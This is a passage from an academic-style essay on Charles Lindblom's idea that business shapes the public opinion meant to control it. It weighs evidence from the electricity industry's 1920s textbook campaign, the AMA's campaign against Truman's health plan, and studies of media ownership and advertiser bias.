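In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes treated the shaping of wishes as a form of power. Dahl had studied who wins open disputes, and Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had added the power to keep a grievance off the agenda. Lukes added a third dimension, in which the powerful prevent the grievance from forming at all. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension* (2013) quotes his suggestion that controlling what other people desire is "the supreme exercise of power". His idea is close to Lindblom's circle, though he did not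 confine it to business. It is also very hard to test, because people who do not complain may simply be content. A researcher who believes they have been kept from seeing what they lose has to say what their real interests are, and may end up substituting her judgement for theirs.

### From authentic wishes to the ability to inquire

Lindblom's *Inquiry and Change* (1990) shifts attention from whether a wish truly belongs to the person who has it to how well she was able to inquire into what she should want. Lindblom called this inquiry probing, and he applied the term to laypeople as well as experts. A tenant who asks her neighbours how they got the landlord to repair the heating is probing, and so is a minister who reads a report on rents. Both usually have to act before they can know the truth, so their probing tends to end in a decision they may later revise rather than in proof.

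Probing has natural limits, because social problems are too hard for anyone's mind to manage. Impairment is the further damage that other people do to it. Lindblom emphasised learned incompetence. In his account, parents teach children not to think certain thoughts, schools often indoctrinate more than they educate, and politicians and advertisers supply constant misrepresentation. In his 2000 interview with Blokland, he gave the example of American high schools, where pupils learn that they should vote but never do anything more, and that politics is a dirty business. Such pupils may know many facts about government and still have no inclination to use them.

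Lindblom's later account treats business as one of several sources of impaired inquiry. The textbook *The policy-making process* (Lindblom and Woodhouse, 1993) has a chapter on impaired inquiry, separate from its chapters on the position of business and on political inequality. The wider theory is more plausible than the 1977 version, since few people would trace all their political habits to companies. But it makes business's part harder to isolate, because a father who tells his daughter not to question her betters may produce the same habit of deference as a company that praises strong management.

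Lindblom still gave elites a special role. He told Blokland that history was in part a long struggle between elites, who want to keep their advantages, and masses, who want to restrain them. Violence is expensive and works badly in the long run, so elites prefer to teach the importance of hierarchy, the need for trust and the dangers of equality and doubt. They come to believe this message themselves, so nobody manages the damage without also being affected by it. A minister who has never seriously considered another way to organise an industry cannot explain the alternatives to voters, even if she wants to. Replacing the people in charge will not help much either. Lindblom thought the American Constitution had enormous shortcomings, but he dreaded a convention to write a new one because of the values the delegates would put into it.

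Lindblom thought that social scientists do some good, but that their inquiry is impaired too. They take much of their sense of what is a problem and what would be a realistic solution from popular thought, so they share the public's impairments. They also acquire some of their own, which he discussed in a chapter called *Professional Impairment*. He complained that a narrow idea of scientific method leads them to prefer proving to probing. A researcher can measure how an advertisement against a tax affects voters much more precisely than she can measure why no party proposed a different tax, so she is likely to study the advertisement. Lindblom did not want experts to settle social problems on the public's behalf, because ordinary people have to contribute so much of the thinking.

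### Two routes to the same vote

An invented example shows how this differs from asking whether a wish is authentic. A country holds a referendum on a law that would let employees of large companies elect a third of the board. Ruth and Dana, who work in the same warehouse, both vote no.

Ruth was taught at school, as if it were a fact of nature, that owners run companies. Her parents told her never to discuss politics at work. She has not heard that any country does things differently, and the only advertisement she saw warned that the law would destroy jobs. She suspects that people like her are not able to choose directors, and she makes her decision in a few seconds.

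Dana starts by asking what a board does. She learns that German companies have had elected employees on their boards for decades without collapsing, which removes one of her fears. A friend who supports the law tells her that the employees' representatives would hear early about plans to close a site. A union official tells her that these representatives often begin to side with management after a year or two. Dana decides she would rather have a stronger union.

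A pollster would record two identical opinions. Other people influenced both women, and Dana consulted more of them, so her vote is, if anything, less "original with" herself in Galbraith's sense. But Dana can say what evidence would change her mind, and she will notice if it turns up. Ruth's vote may be right, and may even be the one she would have cast after a month of reading, but she has no reasons that events could contradict. Companies that helped make her incurious have protected themselves from her control whether or not they changed her vote. The example also suggests a more realistic way to define the unshaped opinion in the earlier model, as what people would think after better inquiry instead of what they would think alone, though no one can observe either directly.

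### Why agreement worried him

Lindblom treated agreement as a warning, and one chapter of *Inquiry and Change* is titled "Convergences as Evidence of Impairment". In his view of probing, people who inquire freely should reach different conclusions, because their values and circumstances differ and nobody can prove the answer to most social problems. When millions of people agree about something as complicated as the economic order, inquiry is unlikely to be the only cause. Lindblom therefore held that discord over ends, values and purposes is the index of a society's competence, and he looked for better solutions in a competition of ideas rather than in scientific or popular consensus.

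This reasoning has a gap, because agreement alone does not show that a society's thinking is impaired. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, writing about science, points out that researchers who all followed the same sound rules and had the same evidence would hold the same opinions. He doubts, though, that such uniformity is the best policy, because the group might find more truth if some members disagreed. This supports the part of Lindblom's position that a society has good reason to keep dissenters around.

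Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, and this agreement is clearly not a symptom of impaired inquiry, because people reached it through generations of open argument against powerful interests. Agreement seems more suspicious when the alternatives never had advocates with a real chance of being heard. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of healthy inquiry, since a company that pays for doubt about a well-established danger adds to disagreement while making everyone's inquiry worse. Lindblom's index partly escapes this objection because it covers disagreement about ends, not facts. But doubt about facts often determines which ends people think they can realistically pursue.

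### Messages meant to control, and the case for banning them

By 2000 Lindblom blamed the persuasion industry more than the market. In *Mind Over Markets* (2001), an excerpt from his book *The Market System*, he doubted the familiar complaint that markets make people greedy and shallow. He pointed out that markets spread at the same time as factories, cities and bureaucracies, and that the Soviet Union acquired the other three without a market system, so it is hard to tell which of them changed people. He also cited surveys in which most people in market societies ranked a challenging job, friendships and family above more money. This is surprising evidence from someone who thought elites largely shaped people's preferences, because people may have learned to say that friendship matters most, just as they may have learned to distrust equality.

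Lindblom was troubled by communication that aims to control people rather than inform them. He told Blokland that nearly all messages from business and politicians did this. He thought they drowned out other voices and offered no real alternatives, because companies' messages resembled one another, as did those of most politicians. They were also untrue so often that people no longer got angry about it. Lindblom thought a market system could do without this industry, and he proposed a drastic remedy. He said that companies have no right to vote and do not need a right to support campaigns, spread political opinions, or sponsor research, education or the arts. He saw no reason to think that markets would collapse even if companies could no longer advertise their products.

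The proposal to ban advertising is the weakest of these. In another essay that DiLorenzo reprints, Hayek describes competition as a process that spreads information and forms people's views of what is best and cheapest. A new firm with a better product has to tell buyers about it, and a ban would mostly protect the brands people already know.

A more serious objection to the ban on political speech is that listeners have an interest in hearing what companies know. A steelmaker may be the only party that knows how a new emissions rule would affect its furnaces. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted corporate spending on referendums, reasoning partly that the value of speech in informing the public does not depend on who is speaking. The ban also has practical problems. Most newspapers belong to companies,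 so the law would have to exempt them, and a rich firm could then buy one. Officials would also have to decide which messages are political, though Lindblom considered them impaired and they have messages of their own to protect.

Lindblom had a reasonable answer to part of this. His ban would apply to companies, so executives could presumably still publish their views as citizens, with their own money. He would also have denied that the ban damaged a healthy competition of ideas, because he did not think one existed. But he judged competence by how much people disagreed, so he should have preferred remedies that add voices to ones that remove them. Governments could pay for research that no company wants to sponsor, or require companies to sign their messages. A signing requirement would have identified Mobil as the source of its anonymous cartoons, though it would not have given readers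 the opposing argument.

His other hope was that a small attentive minority might be enough, as it is among shoppers. But customers who check prices protect those who don't because a shop usually charges everyone the same price, whereas a politician can find out which voters are paying attention and satisfy them alone. And 5 percent of the electorate decides an election only when the rest are closely divided. The attentive few would also have to notice the right things, and on Lindblom's theory the schools that shaped everyone else's thinking also shaped theirs. He was deeply pessimistic about the short run, and told Blokland that a hundred years was perhaps the shortest period over which one could see progress.

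### Who can say that thinking is impaired

Calling someone's thinking impaired requires a standard of healthy thinking, just as a doctor judges an impaired limb against a healthy one. If everyone's thinking is impaired, including that of elites, social scientists and presumably Lindblom himself, there is no such standard, and anyone who calls thinking impaired may only be expressing their own politics. *Power and luck* (2012), a paper on Lukes's website, argues that every conception of power is normatively loaded, because people interpret power from a particular moral and political viewpoint. Conceptions of impairment are likely to be normatively loaded for the same reason.

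Lindblom's examples are open to this charge. He told Blokland that it seems perfectly obvious that more equality would benefit many people, and he treated the public's suspicion of equality as evidence that elites' messages work. A conservative could equally say that universities have impaired their students' respect for tradition. Both diagnoses rest on what people believe rather than how they came to believe it, which gives up the main advantage of talking about probing.

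The theory can still be defended if we use it to judge obstacles to inquiry and not the conclusions people reach. We can say that a school which punishes a question impairs its pupils more than one which allows it, without knowing the right answer or what a perfect school would look like. We can also check whether a message was false, whether people could find out who paid for it, and whether they had ever encountered the main alternative. These comparisons still involve values, but people who disagree about equality could accept most of them. Lindblom could then no longer infer impairment from the popularity of private enterprise without first finding an obstacle.

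### Cultures as a rival explanation

Even someone who accepts that thinking is impaired may doubt that elites are responsible. *An Heretical Heir Of The Enlightenment* (Redner, 1993), a collection of essays on Lindblom's work, includes a chapter called "Impairments Come from Cultures". Its subtitle begins "The Anti-Gramsci", after Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who argued that ruling classes keep power partly by winning consent to their view of the world. The chapter appears to be by Aaron Wildavsky, who had already objected to Lindblom's account of business privilege. Its title fits the theory of culture he developed with several colleagues.

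According to that theory, people belong to a few basic cultures, called hierarchical, egalitarian, individualistic and fatalistic. Each culture filters what its members experience. An individualist notices when a regulation fails and tends to overlook the failures of markets, while an egalitarian does the reverse. A fatalist believes that effort is useless and stays out of politics. All of them can form these views without prompting from companies. If the theory is right, critics of business are as impaired as its admirers, and silencing companies would change little. The theory also suggests a natural safeguard, because people in rival cultures notice one another's blind spots.

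The cultural explanation is a good corrective to Lindblom's habit of finding impairment mainly in views he disliked, but it is partly compatible with his own. Children learn a culture from families, schools and the media, which he listed as sources of impairment, and people with money may be able to influence which cultures grow. The two accounts differ in what they predict when companies spend more on persuasion. If culture explains most of what people think about business, their opinions should follow their way of life and change little. If companies matter as much as Lindblom believed, opinions should shift with that spending, even among people whose way of life has not changed.

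### Errors that nobody recognises

Impairment also threatens the method of small steps that Lindblom had defended since 1959. That method works only if officials notice when a step has failed, or hear from someone who has. People usually notice unemployment and rising prices, but other harms can continue for a very long time without anyone learning from them. Schumpeter observed that generations may suffer from bad hygiene without connecting their illnesses to their habits, and that until the end of the eighteenth century doctors did almost nothing to keep people with smallpox or measles away from others. He expected the problem to be even worse "when some interest fights against recognizing" the cause.

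Impaired citizens can fail to correct an error in several ways. They may not see the harm as a harm, as when miners regard a cough as part of the job. They may see it but blame the wrong cause, or know the cause and assume nothing else is possible. In each case officials receive no complaint and reasonably conclude that the policy works. A firm can therefore avoid regulation if people do not connect it with the damage, even if they do not like the firm.

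Lindblom responded by becoming more critical of society while remaining cautious about changing it. He told Blokland that seeing impaired people and their impaired leaders made him wary of recommending specific reforms, and that he favoured prudent, incremental and testable ones. This is sensible, since a small mistake is easier to reverse than a large one, but small steps add up to improvement only if people can tell which ones were mistakes. The most useful reforms may therefore be those that make results easy to compare. If one city restricts a chemical and a similar city nearby does not, residents of both can see the difference in their hospitals without first having to overcome what they learned at school.

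## Archives and opinion records: what business campaigns changed

To test whether a past campaign changed people's views, researchers need both the sponsor's papers, to see what it planned and paid for, and polls from before and after, to see what the public wanted. American electricity companies left plenty of evidence of their campaign against public power in the 1920s, but nobody was polling the public about it. Both kinds of record exist for the campaign that American doctors ran against national health insurance from 1949.

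### The electricity companies and the textbooks

In the 1920s, an American town could buy electricity from a private company or run its own plant, and the private companies wanted to discourage towns from running their own. More than 500 of the largest companies belonged to the National Electric Light Association (NELA), whose members produced over 90 percent of the country's electricity. According to History News Network's *Indoctrination in Schools?*, the companies did not want to build lines to farms, because it was unprofitable, but they did not want the government to build them either.

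The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how NELA turned to the schools in *The Big Myth* (2023), a history of how American business promoted faith in markets. An excerpt from the book, *How did Americans come to trust markets more than government?*, reports that NELA hired academics to rewrite textbooks and develop courses for the new business schools and economics programmes. NELA also recruited experts to "prove" that private electricity was cheaper, even when the available facts showed otherwise. DeSmog's *How the Electric Utilities Industry Created One of the 'Largest' Propaganda Campaigns* (2023), a sympathetic review, quotes the book's judgement that NELA wanted "to change the way Americans thought about private property, capitalism, and regulation".

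The companies hoped that children who had learned that public ownership was bad would grow up to vote for officials who agreed. This may be the clearest attempt to create the circle Lindblom described, since the companies were trying to shape voters' wishes before they were old enough to vote.

The plan became public because the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The investigation began in 1928, took about six years and documented the campaign in eighty volumes. According to History News Network, the schools effort "backfired spectacularly" because the inquiry made NELA the standard example of capitalism out of control.

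The companies then lost on policy as well. In the 1930s the federal government set up the Tennessee Valley Authority, which generated public power, and the Rural Electrification Administration, which helped bring power lines to farms. The National Association of Manufacturers joined the electricity industry in opposing both. Oreskes and Conway accept that business "mostly" lost these fights. They argue that it lost because people could see for themselves that markets had failed to bring electricity to millions who wanted it, that the government had succeeded, and that farmers with electric light were no less free than before. This fits Schumpeter's point that persuasion is weakest where people can try the product.

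### Who won the longer argument

Oreskes and Conway nevertheless see NELA's campaign as an early part of a longer effort that succeeded. Its main theme was that economic and political freedom depend on each other, so any limit on business threatens every other freedom. The manufacturers' association took up this theme in a multimillion-dollar campaign in the 1930s, and produced pamphlets, radio programmes and films into the 1940s. A group linked to the association paid to bring Hayek and the economist Ludwig von Mises to the United States and arranged university posts for them. Business people also helped Milton Friedman write *Capitalism and Freedom*, and General Electric employed Ronald Reagan to host a television show and tour its factories. Oreskes and Conway write that Americans early in the century were largely suspicious of big business and saw the government as an ally. By the later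 decades, many admired business leaders and saw government as a burden. The historians take the public's acceptance of these claims as proof that "propaganda and persuasion had worked".

The historical records show how businesses tried to persuade the public, but not how much the campaigns changed opinion. Between the 1930s and the 1980s, Americans also lived through a world war, a long boom and the inflation of the 1970s, any of which could have changed what they thought about markets and government. In the earlier model's terms, the change may have been in unshaped opinion rather than in the shaping share. There is also no otherwise identical country without the campaigns to compare with the United States.

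DeSmog makes the bolder claim that the campaign "changed history". Its reviewer writes that private ownership of electricity had been relatively rare in the United States, whereas investor-owned companies served 72 percent of customers by 2017. But according to the same article, NELA's members produced over 90 percent of the country's electricity at the time of the campaign. A share of customers is not strictly comparable with a share of output, but these figures are no evidence that private ownership grew.

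Timing also weakens the case that the campaign failed. A pupil who was 12 in 1925 reached the voting age of 21 in 1934, after Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority. The voters who supported public power in the early 1930s had mostly left school before the altered textbooks arrived, so their votes are weak evidence of whether the textbooks worked. The 1940s are a fairer test. In 1945 and 1946, when those pupils were in their early thirties, about two-thirds of Americans who had heard of President Truman's plan for national health insurance approved of it. This is some evidence that the campaign failed, but a person can want public insurance and private electricity, and approval might have been higher without the textbooks.

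More recent opinion also makes it hard to argue that business won a lasting victory. History News Network cites a survey in which millennials were moving well to the left of earlier generations on economics, and notes that conservatives still complain that schools turn children against capitalism. The companies clearly lost on electricity itself. Nobody knows how much their campaign added to Americans' later trust in markets, and I doubt anyone could now separate its effect from that of the much larger efforts that followed.

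### The doctors' campaign against national health insurance

In 1945 President Harry Truman asked Congress for a national health programme that would use federal taxes to pay for everyone's medical care. The idea became a serious prospect when he unexpectedly won the 1948 election and his party took Congress. The American Medical Association (AMA), whose members included about two-thirds of the country's doctors, charged them a special levy, raised $3.5 million and hired the firm Campaigns, Inc.

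The economists Alsan and Neberai (2024) reconstructed the campaign in *Why Doesn't the United States Have National Health Insurance?* from the papers of Campaigns, Inc., which fill 178 cubic feet of an archive in Sacramento. Clem Whitaker and Leone Baxter, a married couple, had founded the company as the country's first political public relations firm. They had already helped California's doctors defeat a state insurance plan in the assembly by 39 votes to 38. They thought little of ordinary lobbying, because politicians change their minds and lose their seats. They preferred to change voters' views and let the voters do the lobbying because, as Baxter explained, if you can convince the people back home, "you don't have to buttonhole the senator".

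They planned to attach a damaging label to Truman's programme, and Whitaker chose "socialized medicine" because socialism was unpopular. They also planned to enrol as many people as possible in private insurance, so that fewer would want a public scheme. Enrolment goes beyond persuasion as Lindblom described it, because people who have bought private cover have less to gain from a public plan, whether or not anyone has misled them about it.

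Doctors carried out much of the campaign. The firm sent them about 50 million printed items, mostly for patients, with titles such as *The Voluntary Way is the American Way*, and asked the doctors to recommend private insurance during consultations. Doctors also asked local clubs to pass resolutions that the firm had drafted and to send them to Congress. One Kiwanis club sent its resolution without removing the firm's advice on how to adapt the text. In October 1950, shortly before the midterm elections, the firm placed a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country, with a picture of a bald eagle and the question "Who Runs America?"

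The sponsor was a professional body, not a company, which limits what we can learn about business from the case. The doctors did have a commercial motive, since they feared for their incomes and independence. But patients presumably trusted them on medical questions more than they would have trusted an oil company, and few firms can deliver a political message through their customers' own doctors.

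Firms did join in, however. The AMA asked about 23,000 corporations to buy supporting advertisements to run alongside its own, and insurers, pharmacies, shops, banks and manufacturers did so. About 60 percent of the newspapers that carried the main advertisement also carried supporting ones. These firms and trade groups spent $19 million, more than five times the doctors' levy, according to an article in The New Republic that Alsan and Neberai cite. The article's title, "The Crude Big Lie", suggests hostility to the campaign, so the figure may be too high. The other side had much less. Truman's administration planned a publicity campaign but never carried it out, a committee in favour of the plan was short of money, and a 1947 law restricted what unions could spend on politics.

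### Separating the campaign from everything else

Support for Truman's plan fell steeply after 1946, but the Cold War was also getting worse and private insurance was growing for other reasons. A comparison of polls before and after the campaign would mix all of this together. Alsan and Neberai instead used the fact that the campaign was heavier in some places than in others. They defined a place's exposure as

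exposure = (pamphlets per person × share of doctors in the AMA) + (advertisement circulation per person × share of adults likely to read a newspaper)

The first product is large where there were many pamphlets and many doctors willing to hand them out. The researchers estimated newspaper reading from the share of adults with more than five years of schooling or, in the polling data, from whether the respondent had finished high school. They rescaled the two products to count equally. After rescaling, one standard deviation of exposure, a common measure of how much places differ, is about one extra pamphlet or advertisement for every ten people.

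Alsan and Neberai then compared how much support changed in states with different exposure to the campaign. Suppose support fell by 20 points in a lightly exposed state and by 26 points in a heavily exposed one. The shared 20-point fall could have any cause, but the extra 6 points are evidence of the campaign's effect, provided that support would otherwise have fallen equally in both states. They also controlled for income and union membership, because richer workers and stronger unions would have increased private insurance anyway.

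The assumption of equal change is plausible for insurance enrolment. The firm planned the campaign in a hurry, so it had little time to pick favourable places, and enrolment had moved similarly in more and less exposed states from 1946 to 1948. The economists also tested whether the campaign merely coincided with fear of communism. Exposure did not predict what people thought of Russia. About 90 percent of the campaign's advertisements contained words such as "socialism" and "freedom", which hardly appeared in a random sample of other advertisements in the same newspapers a month earlier.

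### The estimates for enrolment and opinion

The table shows results from the July 2025 revision of the paper. Each figure is the estimated effect, in percentage points, of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. Each row adds controls to the one above.

| Controls | Private insurance enrolment | Support for national health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.6 | not estimated |
| State | +2.6 | −7.0 |
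| Income and union membership | +2.0 | −7.5 |
| Date | +2.0 | −6.8 |
| Respondent's own characteristics | not applicable | −5.0 |

Before the campaign, only 3.4 percent of the population had private medical insurance, so 2 points is a large effect. Support for the plan started at 68.4 percent, though Gallup asked only people who had heard of it. All the estimates for support also control for education.

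In the abstract of the 2024 version, Alsan and Neberai wrote that one standard deviation more exposure explained about 20 percent of the rise in enrolment "and a similar decline" in support. The revision keeps this claim. In its appendix, they get 20 percent by dividing 2.6 points, the estimate without controls, by a total rise of 12.8 points. Their preferred estimate of 2.0 points gives about 16 percent, which is only slightly lower but is the better figure to quote.

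The phrase about support is easier to misread. The campaign cut support by an estimated 5.0 to 7.5 points for each standard deviation of exposure, not by 20 points, so the claim makes sense only as a share of the total fall. Applying the appendix's calculation for enrolment to support gives 7.0 of 31.8 points, or about 22 percent.

The evidence on opinion is also weaker than the evidence on enrolment, for several reasons:

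- Only two of the polls in the main analysis came before the campaign, in November 1945 and April 1946, and the next came in March 1949. If heavily exposed places had cooled towards the plan during that gap for some other reason, the method would count this as an effect of the campaign.
- Gallup's wording changed. The question in April 1946 did not contain the word "compulsory", but the later ones did, and this was the campaign's own preferred term. The comparison removes any effect the word had on everyone equally, but not an extra effect on people who had just read a pamphlet against compulsion.
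- The exposure measure for the polls depends partly on whether the respondent finished high school. The economists allowed for a fixed difference between more and less educated people, but not for one that widened after 1946. When they measured exposure by the printed material alone, the effect on opinion was weaker.
- Three of the five later polls took place in 1949, before the main advertisement ran. Any fall they recorded must have come from the pamphlets, the doctors or something else.

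The economists checked their results in many other ways, such as leaving out alternative explanations one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. The estimate of 5.0 points has a standard error of 1.5, so the data are compatible with an effect between about 2 and 8 points. I think the campaign probably lowered support by a few points where it was heaviest, but I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

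More exposed respondents were no more likely to have heard of the plan, so the campaign did not work by informing people. The fall was larger among men, city dwellers and people who had voted Republican, so the campaign seems to have worked best on those who already disliked large government programmes. This is closer to activating an existing belief than to giving people a new one, and a defender of Lindblom would ask where that belief came from.

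These results allow a rough estimate of the shaping share, *s*, for one campaign. Suppose unshaped support is 68.4 percent and the sponsor's position is zero support. A fall of 5.0 points then corresponds to an *s* of about 0.07, and a fall of 7.5 points to about 0.11. These estimates measure the effect of one standard deviation of extra exposure, not of the whole campaign, since even the least exposed places saw some of it. The 68.4 percent starting figure is not fully unshaped either, because the AMA's allies had been fighting public insurance since 1939.

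### From opinion to Congress

Truman's plan never came to a vote, so Alsan and Neberai had no roll call to study and looked for signs of influence elsewhere. Congress received 225 petitions in favour of private insurance, compared with about a dozen each on the Korean conflict and on strengthening the United Nations. In counties with one standard deviation more exposure to the campaign, 4.6 more civic organisations per 100,000 residents passed the firm's resolutions. A politician reading these petitions could easily have mistaken the firm's opinion for that of his constituents.

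The effects on politicians were small and limited to Republicans. Republicans whose constituents had one standard deviation more exposure were 3.7 percentage points more likely to speak against the plan, in a party where 86 percent of remarks about it were already hostile. They were also 5.3 percentage points more likely to oppose a new government department whose head would have been Oscar Ewing, the plan's main advocate. This second association is clear only when the economists count absent members who declared their position as well as those who voted on the floor. Both results come from comparing places at one moment instead of before and after the campaign, so they are weaker evidence than the enrolment results.

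The campaign also had no clear effect on how many people voted Republican in House elections. People can turn against a policy and still vote for a politician who supports it if they care more about other things. The campaign helped weaken a popular proposal, but the study cannot show that Congress would have passed it without the campaign. Doctors' organisations in other countries also opposed national health insurance, and several of those countries adopted it anyway.

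The private insurance may have mattered more in the long run. In Gallup surveys across several later reform debates, people with private insurance were less likely to support a larger federal role. This correlation may not be causal, since people with insurance also tend to have better jobs. But if it is even partly causal, the doctors changed what people stood to gain from reform, so much of the public might have opposed it even after careful thought. The model does not capture such a change well.

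### Smith's study of united business

Mark A. Smith, in *American Business and Political Power* (2000), studied when business wins and loses in American lawmaking after the Second World War. He used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to tell when business was united. The Chamber's members range from large corporations to local shops, so it has reason to avoid questions that divide them. This measure also answers part of the complaint that critics like Lindblom used the word "business" for too many different things.

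Smith found that a united business community tends to lose unless the public is on its side. He argues that this is because the issues that unite business, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media attention. Citizens hear the arguments, and politicians know that voters are watching. A narrow tax break for one industry gets no such attention, so a single firm may do better alone than all of business does together.

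Lindblom expected unity among companies to produce silence, but on the issues Smith studied, it went together with public debate. Lindblom's defence that such laws leave the grand issues untouched has some force, because Smith's method cannot detect an issue that never arises. But it is only a partial answer, because tax rates directly affect the distribution of income, which Lindblom counted as a grand issue.

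In the model, Smith's finding is evidence about responsiveness, *r*. If business loses whenever the public opposes it, public opinion must have a large weight in policy. The finding also limits *s*, because a business community that fully controlled opinion would never face public opposition. But *s* could still be large, as in the model's worked example.

Smith wrote a chapter on how business shapes public opinion, including through think tanks, which are research organisations that try to influence policy. A company can fund a think tank whose staff publish a report against a regulation, and a newspaper may then quote the report as expert opinion, giving readers no reason to think of the company. In the early 1970s, the lawyer Lewis Powell urged business to organise for the long term in a memo to the US Chamber of Commerce. DeSmog reports that Oreskes and Conway credit this memo with spurring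 on groups such as the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute.

Whether think tanks changed opinion is much harder to establish than Smith's main result. Think tanks multiplied in the same years that American opinion became friendlier to markets, but donors may give more when they sense that the public is ready to listen. Policy also affects opinion. After a run of new regulations, some people will decide there are enough, even if no think tank tells them so. This feedback, to which Smith devoted an appendix, can make business appear to have persuaded people who were merely satisfied with the regulations they had already won.

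The values of *s* from the doctors' campaign and *r* from Smith are too limited to calculate how much control the public has. The 0.07 for *s* reflects a little extra exposure to one campaign on one issue, and the 0.9 for *r* is an invented number that only illustrates high responsiveness. Combining them would put the weight of unshaped opinion in policy at about 0.84, which sounds reassuring but is falsely precise.

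### Campaigns that left no papers

The AMA's own archive in Chicago contains nothing about Whitaker and Baxter or their campaign. Researchers know how the campaign worked because the firm's papers survived elsewhere, just as they know about NELA's textbooks because the Senate ordered an inquiry. A sponsor that kept fewer papers and had less determined opponents would have left little to find. The campaigns that historians can study may therefore be unusual, but it is unclear whether they make business look weaker or stronger than it was. Inquiries tend to expose clumsy campaigns, and exposure can make a campaign fail, so these records may understate the power of business. They may also overstate it, because public relations firms like to record their victories. The claim that Campaigns, Inc. had won 58 of its 63 contests, for instance, goes back to a 1949 profile in *Medical Economics*, published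 while the firm was working for the AMA.

Even complete archives would not record what people would have thought without the campaign. Comparing more and less exposed places is a good substitute, but it misses anything that affected all of them equally. If radio broadcasts had cut support for Truman's plan by 10 points in every state, Alsan and Neberai's method would have found no effect from them. The method therefore cannot measure the effect of hearing similar messages over a lifetime, which worried Lindblom most.

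NELA's textbooks could be a partial exception. Presumably only some schools used the altered books. If the Commission's eighty volumes or local school records show which ones did, a researcher could compare how pupils from the two groups of schools voted on public power twenty years later.

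## Studies of companies that own a news or platform channel

The American Medical Association needed doctors and newspapers to carry its message, and Mobil complained that it could not buy the television time it wanted for its views. A company that owns a newspaper or a social network, by contrast, can reach its audience whenever it likes, at little extra cost, and no outside editor can refuse it. It is less clear whether owners use their channels to protect themselves, and whether doing so changes audiences' minds.

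Much of the research on media bias measures general political slant, such as a newspaper's tendency to favour Republicans over Democrats. Only a narrower kind, slant in favour of the owner's own interests, is direct evidence of circularity. A newspaper that plays down a bill that would enrich its owner's company is keeping information from people who could have used it to control the company. If a newspaper attacks gun control, the reason may simply be that its owner dislikes gun control or that its readers are conservative. General slant can still help the owner indirectly if it elects politicians who leave the company alone, but researchers then have to show those further steps as well.

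### Newspapers whose owners stood to gain

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened the restrictions on owning television stations. In *Corporate ownership and news bias*, Gilens and Hertzman (2000) compared coverage of the proposal in American newspapers whose owners stood to gain from it with coverage in those whose owners did not. They were testing the claim that corporate owners lead newsrooms to play down the growing concentration of media ownership, and they found that coverage differed substantially depending on the owner's financial interests.

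All the papers covered the same proposal, so its importance cannot explain the difference. But companies with television interests may differ from other newspaper owners in size or in how they report on Washington, and either could produce a gap. Still, because the finding concerns the owner's own interests, it is much better evidence of circularity than a finding that some papers lean left and others right.

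Another part of the Act gave existing broadcasters free use of airwaves worth between $11 billion and $70 billion, which opponents called one of the largest corporate welfare programmes in American history. Snider and Page, in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, concluded that media owners' economic interests affected their news coverage of this provision. They advised caution in generalising because the owners had so much at stake, and most news stories do give an owner far less reason to interfere. But the laws that do most to control a media company also tend to put the most money at stake for it, so these unusual cases may be the important ones for popular control.

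Outsiders rarely find proof that an owner interfered. A later paper, also called *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, argues that this lack of proof should not reassure anyone. It compares biased broadcasters to interest groups and politicians, who have strong incentives to help each other in ways that nobody can verify. American courts and the Federal Communications Commission had demanded hard evidence of bias to justify limits on media ownership. The paper proposes that they accept the appearance of bias instead.

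The diagnosis is plausible, but the proposed standard is too weak because it would make every owner with something to gain appear biased. Motive is already the easiest part of the circle to establish. Comparing newspapers with different owners, as Gilens and Hertzman did, is better because it doesn't require owners to admit bias or researchers to assume it.

The 1996 Act may have been a partial exception to the secrecy, since broadcasters had a lot of money at stake and very little time. One broadcaster, Nick Evans, wrote to Senator Bob Dole and mentioned the influence of Evans's stations. A letter like this can work without changing any viewer's opinion, because a senator who fears hostile coverage may give in before it airs. In the earlier model, that would reduce responsiveness, *r*, and leave the shaping share, *s*, unchanged. Owning a channel can therefore weaken popular control either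 by shaping public opinion or by making politicians less responsive to it, and a study of news coverage detects only the shaping.

### Advertisers and readers

A company can also influence a newspaper it does not own by buying advertisements in it. This is hard to demonstrate, because a paper may ignore a story about an advertiser only because it would bore readers. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, by Graham Beattie and colleagues, avoids this problem by examining safety recalls, in which carmakers call in vehicles to fix a defect. Carmakers want less coverage of recalls, but readers want more because their safety may depend on it. If papers give less coverage to recalls by their regular advertisers, readers' tastes are unlikely to be the reason.

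One study compared carmakers' advertising in American newspapers with coverage of recalls between 2000 and 2014. Papers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised in them more regularly over the previous two years. The finding concerns consumers' control of business more than voters'. A driver who never hears that a manufacturer fitted faulty brakes cannot respond by buying from a competitor. The carmaker benefits from her not knowing about the fault rather than from a change in her preferences, which is closer to what Lindblom later called impairment.

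Ownership explains much less about newspapers' politics in general. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how closely the language of American daily newspapers resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. They found that readers prefer news from their own side and that papers respond strongly to this preference, which accounts for about 20 percent of the variation in slant, far more than the owner's identity does.

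This is good evidence against the idea that proprietors choose their readers' politics, and it supports Hayek's view that competing producers have to follow the customer. But it does not contradict the studies of the Telecommunications Act. Members of both parties voted for the Act in large numbers, so a paper could have hidden its owner's stake in it without sounding more Republican or Democratic, and an index built from the parties' language would miss that bias. Readers' preferences also offer little protection against this kind of bias, because few readers would cancel a subscription over an omission they don't know about.

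### Facebook's appeal to its users in India

Social networks can leave things out, as newspapers can, but they can also ask their users to act. Facebook did this in India to defend Free Basics, which let people who could not afford the internet open selected websites for free on a mobile phone. The service depended on mobile operators being allowed to charge different prices for different websites. In December 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) asked the public whether it should permit such pricing. Opponents wanted net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all content alike.

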